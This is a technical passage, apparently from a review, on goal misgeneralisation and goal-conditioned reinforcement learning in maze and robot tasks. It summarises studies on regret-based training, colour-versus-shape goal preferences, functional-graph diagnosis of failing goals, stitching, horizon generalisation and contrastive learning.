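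Langosco and colleagues had already found that agents trained with twice as many chests as keys went out of their way to gather all the keys when tested with twice as many keys as chests. Some even tried to reach the keys in their inventory, which was displayed in the corner of the screen.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first trained agents by domain randomisation, drawing each training level at random from a fixed distribution. The cheese can be in the corner in nearly every level of such a distribution, so domain randomisation doesn't guarantee that the goal varies much. The researchers tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels.

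| Task | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels at which ordinary training avoided the failure |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Right-hand end | 2% greatly reduced it; they tried no smaller positive share |
| Cheese in the Corner | Top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collecting keys | About 10% |

Cheese in the Corner needed far more variation than CoinRun, even though the cheese in its distinguishing levels could be anywhere. This may be because a CoinRun agent running right crosses much of the level and hits some coins by accident, so it has a chance to learn that coins bring the reward, while a mouse heading for a corner may seldom run into the cheese. The dish task might need less variation because its agents must already find an object in every level and only have to learn which of the two objects matters. Nobody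 has tested these explanations, and the experiments also differ in their images and training.

The threshold also depends on the length of training. In the dish task, training for substantially longer made agents slightly more robust. This is compatible with the theorem, because longer training can bring a policy closer to the best average performance, where even a small loss matters.

### Choosing levels by regret

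If informative levels are rare, a training method could look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with *regret*, the difference between the best return that any policy could get in a level and the return that the current policy gets:

regret = best possible return − actual return

If the mouse could have earned a return of 0.9 by reaching the cheese but goes to the corner instead, its regret in that level is 0.9. If the cheese is in the corner, its regret is close to 0. Low return alone would be a worse guide than high regret, because some levels are impossible and every policy gets a return of 0 in them.

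The *minimax regret* objective is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. We can imagine an adversary that keeps picking the levels where the current policy has the most regret. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks levels with the cheese far from the corner, and the mouse has to train on them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective prevents goal misgeneralisation. In their main setting the agent sees the whole level, so a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level and have no regret. Any policy within ε of this ideal has average regret of at most ε, whichever levels the adversary picks. The adversary could pick the levels that the agent meets after training, so the policy is within ε of optimal there too. The result does not depend on the share α.

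The guarantee assumes that the training method can generate distinguishing levels and that the reward in them is correct. If the agent sees only part of the level, even the best policy may have some unavoidable regret, which can weaken the guarantee.

Real training methods only approximate the adversary. One tested method, PLR⊥ (a form of prioritised level replay), stores levels with high estimated regret. It alternates between training the agent on stored levels and sampling new ones to see whether any should be added. A second method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

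Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One estimator uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. The other, called the oracle, calculates the true maximum with a graph algorithm, which is possible only because the tasks are simple.

In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of levels were distinguishing, but every combination of method and estimator avoided the failure. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000.

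The other combinations each failed below some threshold. The method can only replay levels it has already encountered, so it has nothing to select if distinguishing levels never occur. When the researchers allowed ACCEL's edits to create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the training distribution contained none.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than ordinary training. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the highest return so far is a poor estimate of the highest possible return. The estimator then makes it seem that the agent has little left to learn from these levels.

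The researchers also mapped how one agent from each type of training responded to different cheese positions, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels or a more advanced method handled a larger proportion of the positions. Following the goal is therefore a matter of degree, and an average score can hide the cheese positions where an agent ignores the goal.

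### The same place, a different look

When only the goal's position varies, an agent has to recognise the goal by its appearance, and it could use any of several features, such as colour or shape. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in a random place each time, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

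Training had given the agent no reason to prefer either object. Going to the gem is a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, but correct if the designer wanted it to seek yellow things. The agent's choice does show that randomising the goal's position in training had not made it look for the exact kind of object it trained on.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with this comparison. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made line objects disappear about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time, so the agent often could not have chosen the red line because it could not see it. The objects that remained could consist of one to four coloured pixels, which leaves little shape to recognise.

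They therefore built a simpler version with five-by-five mazes, pure colours and objects whose shapes remained visible, and removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run now took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents.

An agent going to one object will sometimes step on the other. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a visible yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated choosing an object in 80% of trials as a full preference for it.

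The researchers first trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the levels it sees. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

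The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and it gets the same reward in each case. An agent that relies on the red grid cannot see a green line well, so it goes to the yellow gem. To an agent that relies on the green grid, the green line looks just like the yellow line from training and the gem has the wrong shape, so this agent goes to the line.

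The original background textures were not equally bright in the three colours, so the researchers checked this explanation with 100 more agents trained on black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. Agents that favoured the green line also tended to choose the yellow gem over the red line. This relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56), so the choice of colour grid explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

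One of their results contradicts a purely colour-based account. They trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only the red grid contains the line. They expected the agents not to vary, but when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly. The researchers could not explain this.

They also trained 512 agents on a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and looked for unusual ones. Only one of the 512 was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than moving at random when both lines were red, green or blue. A preference measured in one agent may therefore be weak evidence about other agents trained the same way.

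### Training on one goal and then another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied appearance more systematically. Their agents navigate 8 by 8 mazes to reach an object such as a red cross. The objects come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which gives 12 possible goals. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step, so it scores higher by taking a shorter route.

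The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, one of the red or black objects. This produced 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. For a later part of the study, they trained 190 more agents in mazes with a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

The goal's position varied from episode to episode, because the agent and the goal started each one in random squares of a new maze. The goal's appearance changed at most once, between the two stages.

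For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They placed each agent in 100 mazes for every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it ran out of time. In this study, an agent's "preference" means only how often each of these outcomes occurred.

The researchers first tested whether each agent's preferences were consistent. For each agent, they scored every object using the Elo system that ranks chess players, so that a larger difference between two scores means a more lopsided choice. No set of scores could fit an agent that chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in the rest. Excluding near-ties, 89.73% of these predictions were correct. The agents'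 choices between unfamiliar objects were fairly consistent, although training had not required this.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross would tend to choose a cross of another colour over another red object. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black had the weakest of the training features. The maze walls were also black, which may partly explain black's weak effect.

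After training on a second goal, agents still valued features of the first, even ones that played no part in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature's influence grew and the agents learned less about the new one than they would have otherwise. An agent trained on a red cross and then a red ring would value rings less than one whose first goal had not been red. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued a wider range of objects.

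### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone, with a model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list of ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object has a list of features φ, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. The model gives the object a value

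v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of numbers that controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects others. If the object is alone in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches it is eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the one with the higher value is the more likely choice.

The model then simulates training by changing w in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach its goal. If training runs until the goal's value stops rising, the result is

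w′ = w + Sᵀφ · (1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

Here φ describes the training goal, and τ limits how high the goal's value can go. The formula makes the smallest change to w that brings the goal's value to 1/τ, just as the steering formula used by Taufeeque and colleagues raises a probe's reading to a chosen level. A second stage of training starts from the w that the first stage produced and applies the same procedure to the new goal.

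With the fitted numbers, including τ = 0.698, training raises the goal's value to about 1.43. If the goal is a red cross and every value starts at zero, a blue cross ends up with 63% of the red cross's value and a red ring with 25%. The model therefore predicts that the agent will favour the matching shape over the matching colour.

If the agent then trains on a black ring, which shares neither colour nor shape with the red cross, the red cross keeps about 90% of its value because this training changes w mainly in ways that do not affect red or crosses. If the second goal is a red ring instead, it already has a quarter of the value it needs from the first stage. The agent therefore has less left to learn, and in the model this is why the new feature has a weaker effect.

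Brown and Young fitted 57 shared numbers to all 298 agents. The model then named the more frequently chosen object correctly 87.71% of the time, or 79.03% when they left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. To compare models, they used a measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed frequencies, where lower is better:

| Model | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
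| The same model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| The same model, using only the last goal | 0.204 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 |

The first goal clearly matters, since predictions are much worse when the model leaves it out. Accounting for the order of the goals improves the predictions only slightly overall, but order makes a large difference for some pairs. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training still predicted the two-stage agents much better than assuming equal chances did.

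The study used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent with a single random seed. Because the seed mattered so much in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the results for individual agents are less reliable than the patterns across hundreds of agents.

### Shape or colour?

Brown and Young's result appears to conflict with the yellow gem experiment, where the agent usually matched colour, but the agents saw their goals at very different resolutions. Brown and Young drew each maze square as 16 by 16 pixels, so the shapes were easy to tell apart. In the largest of the original mazes, a square was only two or three pixels wide, and colour was often the only visible feature of the goal.

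The choice of colours matters too. Yellow appears in two of the three colour grids, so an agent could partly match it using either one, and the red line in the original test matched only one of the two. Brown and Young's red and blue each used a single grid. The networks also differed, and earlier research had found that image classifiers of the type Brown and Young used tend to rely on shape.

Even in their own data, shape did not always have a stronger effect than colour. In the fitted model, crosses have a strength of 8.9 and rings and pluses about 6.1 each, compared with 4.8 for blue and 4.5 for red, but diamonds are below both colours at 3.5. The feature agents follow depends on how clearly each one shows up in the image and, in the simplified maze, on the random seed, so we can't conclude that agents in general follow shape or that they follow colour.

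A designer who wants an agent to go to lines of any colour could vary the colour during training, so that an agent relying on colour gets less reward. None of these three studies varied the colour between episodes. They show that changing a goal's position does not determine which aspects of its appearance the agent will follow, but they do not measure how much the appearance must vary before the agent follows the intended goal.

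All of this evidence is behavioural. The researchers did not look in the agents' networks for the ten numbers in Brown and Young's model. An agent that consistently chooses crosses might have one internal pattern for "the object to reach", or many separate responses to crosses in different parts of the maze, and either could produce the same choices in all 276 tests.

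## Which goals do trained agents still fail to reach?

An agent can follow the goal in most episodes and still fail on particular goals, or on particular pairs of start and goal. These failures offer a clue to how its network works. A policy that compares the agent's position with the goal's should succeed on nearly every pair, whereas a policy made of many separately learned responses should fail on pairs that training didn't cover well. But an agent may also fail because it hasn't finished learning, or because it can't get through some of the places on the way.

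### Kinds of test

What a test can reveal depends on what it changes:

| What changes at test | Example on the five-by-five board | What success counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The start | Training always starts in the bottom-left corner, and the test starts anywhere | A memorised route from one corner |
| The goal, within the trained range | The centre cell is never the goal in training | A separate entry for each goal |
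| The goal, outside the trained range | All training goals are in the left three columns, and the test goals are in the right two | Blending responses to neighbouring goals |
| The layout | The test adds walls or moves them | Routes that suit only one set of walls |
| The pairing of start and goal | Training trips are at most three moves long, and the test runs from corner to corner | A stored response for each pair |

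A test can also change the goal's appearance, as Brown and Young did with a new colour and new shapes.

An agent's failure to reach a goal is harder to interpret than its success. A goal outside the trained range often lies in a region the agent has rarely visited, so the agent may fail because its surroundings are unfamiliar, even if it handles the goal correctly. Schaul and colleagues avoided this problem in their four-room test because the cells of the fourth room had appeared in training as states. In a new layout, the agent may represent the goal's location correctly but be unable to get around the walls.

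### What an average can hide

*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (Dash, preprint, May 2026) shows that an average success rate can hide failures on particular goals. Dash trained agents on an open 8-by-8 board with the same moves and reward as the 5-by-5 example. The network receives four numbers, the coordinates of the agent's cell and of the goal, and estimates the value V(s, g). The agent then moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, though during training it sometimes moves at random to explore.

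Each agent trained for 500 episodes of up to 16 moves, with the start and the goal drawn at random from the whole board. The main agents used temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts a cell's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next cell. Dash trained 20 agents that differed only in their random seed, then tested each one with exploration switched off on all 4,032 pairs of start and goal. Their success rates ranged from 0.26 to 0.67, with a mean of 0.44.

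Success rates also vary widely between goals, so the mean is a poor guide to any single one. Dash counts a goal as a failure if the agent reaches it from fewer than a quarter of the possible starts. The published counts imply that about 52% of goals failed by this standard, while the best-supported 35% had an average success rate of 0.915.

### Turning a policy into a graph

To find out why the agent fails to reach particular goals, Dash fixes one goal g and looks at what the agent does from every cell. Without exploration, the agent always makes the same move from the same cell, so each cell s has one successor, written f_g(s). Drawing an arrow from each cell to its successor gives a *functional graph*.

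Because the board is finite, an agent that follows the arrows eventually either reaches the goal, where the episode ends, or returns to a cell it has already visited and repeats the same loop forever. The goal and each such loop are *attractors*, and the cells whose arrows lead to an attractor form its *basin*. Every cell belongs to exactly one basin, and the goal's basin contains exactly those cells from which the agent would reach the goal given unlimited time.

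The wrong attractors come from false peaks in the value estimates, where the network gives a cell other than the goal a higher value than every other cell within two moves. The agent moves to that cell, has to step off it, and then steps straight back on. At the edge of the board, it can also get stuck by pushing against the wall.

### Local goal support

Dash measures how well the arrows around a goal lead into it with a quantity called *local goal support*:

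LGS(g) = (neighbours of g whose arrow points to g) / (all neighbours of g)

A goal in the interior has four neighbours, so its support can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the support is 0, the goal is unreachable. The agent moves one cell at a time, so it can only enter the goal from a neighbour, and none of the neighbours' arrows points to the goal.

Full support does not guarantee that an agent reaches its goal. The agent can move into the goal from all four neighbouring squares but get stuck in a loop elsewhere when it starts farther away. Among the main agents, Dash found 34 interior goals with full support but success below 0.75.

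A single trained policy can reach some goals more reliably than others, even when they are close together. The goals (3,4) and (4,3) are diagonally adjacent near the middle of the board. When the goal is (3,4), all four neighbours lead into it, there is no competing basin, and the agent succeeds from every start. When the goal is (4,3), only some of the neighbours lead into it. From most cells the agent ends up in a loop in the upper part of the board, and it reaches the goal mainly from the lower left. When the goal is (7,3), on the edge, the support is zero and the agent never reaches it.

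The coordinates given to the network for goals (3,4) and (4,3) differ by one in each position, and both goals are easy to reach on an open board, so the difficulty of the trip cannot explain the contrast. This agent had not learned a rule that works the same way for every goal, such as matching the column and then the row.

Dash also used local support to flag failures, predicting that a goal would fail if its support was 0.5 or less. For the main agents, 92.1% of the flagged goals did fail, and the rule flagged 92.9% of all failures, which gives an F1 score of 0.925 out of 1. This is a diagnosis of a finished agent, since both the support and the success rate come from the same set of arrows. It is useful mainly because checking a goal's neighbours takes less work than running the agent from all 63 starts.

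Flagging only the goals with zero support, meaning that no neighbour leads into them, provably gives no false alarms, but it catches only 17.1% of the failures. Most failing goals had at least one neighbour that led into them, but from most starts the agent never reached such a neighbour.

### How often the goal dominates

Dash repeated the analysis in four other settings, with 20 agents in each. One sampled edge goals about three times as often as interior ones. Another replaced TD learning with Monte Carlo learning, which adjusts a cell's value towards the discounted reward that followed in the episode. The third used a board with walls and a narrow passage, and the fourth used a 12 by 12 board.

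The five settings produced 7,760 graphs, one for each combination of agent and goal. Dash calls a graph *goal-dominant* if the goal's basin covers at least three quarters of the cells, and only 17.4% of the graphs were goal-dominant. In 54.1%, a single competing attractor's basin covered at least half of the cells and more than the goal's basin did. In most of the others, the cells were split among several attractors.

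| Setting | Pairs of start and goal | Goal-dominant graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8, TD learning | 4,032 | 34.1% |
| 8 by 8, more edge goals | 4,032 | 35.2% |
| 8 by 8, Monte Carlo learning | 4,032 | 5.7% |
| 8 by 8, with walls | 2,652 | 11.0% |
| 12 by 12, TD learning | 20,592 | 9.6% |

The pooled rate of 17.4% is not typical of any of these settings. The 12 by 12 board has the most goals, so it accounts for 37% of the graphs and lowers the pooled rate.

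### Short training or a missing goal representation?

It is premature to conclude that these agents have no general representation of the goal, because they had so little training. Each run had 500 episodes, which covered at most one in eight of the 4,032 possible pairs of start and goal. Each goal came up about eight times, and the agent moved largely at random in the early episodes. A run included at most 8,000 moves in total.

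The 12 by 12 agents also had 500 episodes, but about five times as many pairs to cover, so each goal came up only three or four times. Too little practice could explain their lower share of goal-dominant graphs, but so could long trips being harder to learn. The board with walls has fewer pairs than the open board, but agents did much worse on it, so practice per pair cannot be the only factor.

The same numbers provide some evidence of shared learning. A success rate of 0.44 corresponds to about 1,770 pairs, so the average agent succeeded on at least 1,270 pairs that had never been the start and goal of a training episode. Some of these pairs may still have been familiar, because the agent could have crossed the starting cell during another trip to the same goal.

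The failures also arise in the value estimates, which are not closely tied to whether the network represents the goal. A network could represent the goal's coordinates accurately in every layer and still estimate the highest value in the wrong place. As Dash describes the updates, they also never set a target for the value of the goal cell, because the episode ends on arrival. A neighbouring cell's arrow therefore points to the goal only if the network extends the high values of the surrounding cells to the goal cell, which may explain some of the missing support.

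Training for longer, until the success rate levels off, and redrawing the graphs at intervals would help to separate these explanations. If the false peaks shrink with more training, the blind spots came from too little training. If some goals still fail long after the others are reliable, even with extra practice, the cause is more likely to be the network or the learning method. Sampling more edge goals did not test this, because it reduced practice on interior goals. Agents trained that way had a mean success rate of 0.46, ranging from 0.15 to 0.70.

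Dash drew training goals from the entire board and did not deliberately exclude any for testing. Holding out a goal would test whether the agent can reach one it has never practised. Suppose the agent never had (3,4) as its goal and trained until it could reach all the others. If the arrows then converged on (3,4) as well, the agent would have to be computing its moves from the coordinates in a way that extends to new goals. If they converged on neighbouring goals but not on (3,4), its responses would depend on having practised each goal.

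### Goals outside the trained region

Other researchers have deliberately withheld goals, often in *offline* learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded attempts. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, began with a task in which the agent is a point that moves on a plane. Most of the recorded goals were on the upper half of a circle with a radius of 10, and the test goals were spread around the whole of that circle and a second one with a radius of 20. The best policy for every goal on the plane is simply to move towards it.

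Whether agents found this policy depended on how they learned. Plain imitation of the recorded actions worked well when the recordings came from an expert but failed when the recordings were noisy. A "pessimistic" method, which gives low values to actions missing from the recordings, stayed in the upper half when trained on clean expert data.

Yang and colleagues then built a benchmark of 26 tasks for a simulated robot arm and hand. Nine tasks use the same kinds of start and goal as the recordings, and 17 change one or both. They tested each agent on 200 random goals per task and averaged over five seeds. In one group of tasks, the arm pushes an object across a table, and in all the recordings the object both starts and ends on the right-hand side. The table gives success rates for plain imitation and for one version of GOAT, a method that the researchers designed:

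| Object starts | Goal | Plain imitation | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 78.9% | 96.2% |
| Left | Right | 33.5% | 78.8% |
| Right | Left | 25.6% | 75.6% |
| Left | Left | 20.9% | 75.6% |

Moving the start to the unfamiliar side hurt performance almost as much as moving the goal there. An experimenter who tested only the left-to-left case could easily blame the new goals for a failure that the new starts alone would have caused.

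Across the benchmark, GOAT averaged 91.2% success on familiar tasks and 70.9% on unfamiliar ones, compared with 59.5% and 21.7% for plain imitation. Results varied widely between tasks. When the arm had to slide an object to a distant goal, GOAT succeeded only 25.1% of the time, and plain imitation never succeeded.

GOAT still imitates the recordings, but it relabels attempts with goals they reached and gives more weight to actions with high estimated value. It also gives more weight to pairs of state and goal for which the value estimates are uncertain. The researchers added the components one at a time, and weighting by estimated value brought one of the largest gains on the 17 unfamiliar tasks, 24.3 percentage points. Both methods learned from recordings of the same goals, so the variety of goals in training does not by itself determine how far an agent generalises.

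Network design can also help. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a network with rotation built in, so that rotating the scene rotates the agent's action by the same amount. In one test, the training goals were all in one quadrant of the workspace, and about three quarters of the test goals were outside it. This network did better than an ordinary one. But both did worse than when they trained on goals from the whole workspace, even though rotation can move a goal from the trained quadrant into any other.

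### New layouts and new kinds of task

Many recent studies of unseen goals use *OGBench* (2024), a benchmark for offline learning with eight types of environment and 85 datasets. *Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (2026) adds a random maze generator to the benchmark and tests agents in five layouts they have never seen, with five seeds for each.

In medium-sized mazes with one type of recording, a point-shaped agent reached 89.1% of the goals using GCIQL and 90.7% using QRL, both existing methods, but none using three other methods. With recordings of shorter trips, GCIQL reached 99.3% but QRL only 57.0%. All of these agents used a planner at test time, so the scores reflect the planner as well as whatever the agents had learned about goals.

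A goal can also be a whole task. *SpecRLBench* (2026) tests agents on task specifications they did not train on. It lists several problems as underexplored, including how to satisfy unseen specifications both reliably and efficiently, and how to adapt to new basic propositions, the elements that make up a specification. An agent that can recombine familiar propositions may still be unable to interpret a new one.

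### New combinations of familiar starts and goals

An agent's training may include a start and a goal but no trip from one to the other. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024) calls success in such cases *combinatorial generalisation*. In one of its examples, no recorded trip goes from state 2 to state 4, but an agent can get there by combining parts of different trips. Researchers often call this *stitching*.

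In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a grid world to pick up boxes and carry them to target positions. In training, the boxes started in one quarter of a 6 by 6 board and had to go to an adjacent quarter. In the test, the boxes had to go to the diagonally opposite quarter. The agents had seen every starting arrangement and every goal arrangement before, but not in these pairings. They trained on 500 million moves, over 60,000 times as many as Dash's.

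With one box, an agent trained with DQN, a temporal-difference (TD) method, did almost perfectly in both training and testing. With more boxes its test performance fell, and with four it failed every test despite extensive training.

However, the failures with several boxes may have little to do with the goal. To keep to arrangements it saw in training, the agent would have to move all the boxes to an adjacent quarter first and then to the target quarter. If it carries one box diagonally too early, the boxes are spread over the board in a way that never occurred in training. The researchers saw more failures from such unfamiliar arrangements as the number of boxes grew.

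Another test, on a 5 by 5 board, removed this complication. In training, one of three boxes was already on its target, so the agent had to move only two. In the test it had to move all three, but training had included every arrangement it could meet on the way. Most of the methods did nearly as well in the test as in training, including some Monte Carlo methods, which have no explicit mechanism for combining trips.

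Enlarging the value network from two hidden layers of 256 units to eight layers of 1,024 units narrowed the gap further, and made more difference than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo learning. A blind spot in a small network like Dash's may therefore disappear in a larger one trained on the same goals.

### Goals farther away than any in training

Distance creates new pairs too. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals will also reach distant ones. Their answer depends on a property that they call *planning invariance*. Suppose w is a waypoint on the best route from s to g. A planning-invariant policy acts the same way whether its target is the goal or the waypoint:

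π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

Suppose the agent takes the best route to anything within a distance c. A goal at distance 2c has a waypoint halfway, and the agent makes the best move towards that waypoint. Planning invariance means that it makes the same move whether its target is the waypoint or the goal. It can repeat this until the goal is within c, so it takes the best route to everything within 2c. The same argument extends its range to 4c, 8c and so on.

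Myers and colleagues prove that success on short trips extends to longer ones if the policy is based on a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from start to goal is never greater than the total distance through an intermediate state. The proof also requires the agent to be optimal on short trips everywhere. It covers new pairings of starts and goals the agent has already encountered, but not new states, such as a goal in an unexplored room.

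Real agents make errors, so the researchers define η as the share of the success rate that remains each time the distance to the goal doubles. With η = 0.5, an agent that always reaches nearby goals reaches one in eight goals at eight times the distance. With η = 0.8, it reaches about half. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.5 for some networks without the triangle inequality built in and about 0.8 for a network with it. The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. The results depended on the learning method and the network, and none of the agents generalised perfectly.

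Building in the triangle inequality does not always help. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate in their box-carrying tasks. They suspect it was unnecessary there, because every trip in their grid is the same length in both directions.

An agent with planning invariance chooses the same next move for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way to it. The part of the network that selects the move may therefore represent the two similarly, and Myers and colleagues describe their argument in terms of similar internal representations for long and short trips. So an agent that reliably reaches distant goals need not have a pattern in that part of the network that identifies only the final goal.

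Changing the training goals can have a much larger effect than any of these differences between networks. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) used OGBench mazes where the recorded trips cover at most four cells, but some test trips cross the entire maze. The paper's basic agent imitates the recorded actions. Its goal in training is always a later state from the same recording, so it never trains on a start and a goal that are far apart.

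The researchers then trained a second network to predict where the agent could end up by switching from one recorded trip to another. During imitation, they drew half of the goals from these predictions. For comparison, they also tried imagined goals from a model that learned only from where individual trips led. The table shows the percentage of successful test trips:

| Maze | Recorded goals only | Imagined goals from single trips | Imagined goals across trips |
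|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 55 | 70 | 99 |
| Large | 26 | 28 | 97 |
| Giant | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| With teleporters | 44 | 48 | 66 |
| Average | 31 | 37 | 79 |

Imagined goals helped much more when they paired starts and goals from different trips. In the giant maze, the basic agent failed completely, but the success rate rose to 54% when the researchers changed only the goals that accompanied the recorded actions. At least for the trips it then completed, the agent had lacked the right training pairs, not the ability to represent distant goals.

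The same change raised the average success rate from 29% to 56% in mazes that the agent saw as images, and from 13% to 52% in robot manipulation. In the robot manipulation experiments, each training recording contained a single step, such as moving one cube or pressing one button, while the test tasks had several steps.

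## What do agents learn when the goal is given to them as an input?

An agent that receives its goal as an input still needs some reward to learn from, but in a large environment an untrained agent almost never reaches its goal. The usual remedy is to keep the recorded actions and change the goals attached to them, much as Lawson and colleagues did with imagined goals.

### Relabelling failed episodes

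Suppose the goal on the five-by-five board is the top-right corner, but the agent has wandered to the centre when time runs out. The episode is still an example of how to reach the centre. *Hindsight relabelling* stores the episode a second time, with the centre as its goal and the reward the agent would have earned for getting there. This works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. The learning method must be able to learn from actions chosen for a different goal.

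In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) first tested the technique on a row of bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting row into a random target row. DQN, a standard method, solved rows of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A 50-bit row has about 10¹⁵ possible states. The researchers then used another standard method to train a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The most useful replacement goals were states that the agent reached later in the same episode.

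With relabelling, the goals an agent pursues while collecting data (its *commanded* goals) can differ from the goals attached to that data when the network learns from it (its *training* goals). An agent can therefore train on many goals while always pursuing the same one. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried this with the robot arm, and relabelling still helped a great deal. The arm learned even faster when the commanded goals varied, so they recommend training on several goals even if only one matters. Their results concern learning speed, and they did not examine what the networks represented.

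### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, turned relabelling into a complete learning method that needs no rewards. One network converts the current state and a possible action into a vector φ(s, a), and another converts the goal into a vector ψ(g) of the same length. The score for taking action a when the goal is g is their dot product:

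f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

This is the two-stream design of Schaul and colleagues with the action added. To train it, the method picks a state and action from the recordings and pairs them with a state g⁺ that the agent reached later in the same episode. It also pairs them with a state g⁻ drawn at random from all the recordings. Training then maximises

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

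where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. This raises the score of states that really followed the action and lowers the score of random ones. The gap between the action and the later state varies, and short gaps are more common.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the best possible score is

f(s, a, g) = log [ P(g | s, a) / P(g) ]

Here P(g | s, a) is the probability that g is the later state when the agent takes action a in state s, and P(g) is the probability that g is the later state overall. A score of 0 means the action makes the goal neither more nor less likely than average.

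For example, suppose an agent is in the centre of the board and each vector has two numbers, with φ(s, up) = (1, 0.2) and φ(s, down) = (−0.8, 0.2).

| Goal | ψ(g) | Score for "up" | Score for "down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the column | (1, 0.5) | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Bottom of the column | (−1, 0.5) | −0.9 | 0.9 |

Since e^1.1 is about 3, moving up makes the agent about three times as likely as average to reach the top cell later, while moving down makes it half as likely as average. Switching to the other goal vector, with everything else unchanged, reverses the agent's preference.

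This design includes a goal vector, ψ(g), so finding one is not evidence that training on randomised goals produced it. The trained agent may also not use the vector to choose its actions. If there are only a few possible actions, the agent can compare their scores directly. Robots have a continuous range of movements, so the researchers train a separate network, the actor, to choose actions with high scores. The actor receives the goal itself rather than ψ(g), which belongs to the critic. In CoinRun, an actor and a critic learned different proxies, so ψ(g) is only indirect evidence of what the actor represents.

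The scores also depend on how the agent behaved while collecting data. They pool trips the agent made with different commanded goals, so two neighbouring cells can have a low score if the agent rarely moved from one to the other.

### What deeper networks learn about a maze

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) found that the depth of the network affects whether the vectors capture how many steps apart two places are. The paper used a version of contrastive reinforcement learning that compares the two vectors by their distance instead of their dot product. It tested networks with up to 1,024 layers, whereas most earlier work used two to five.

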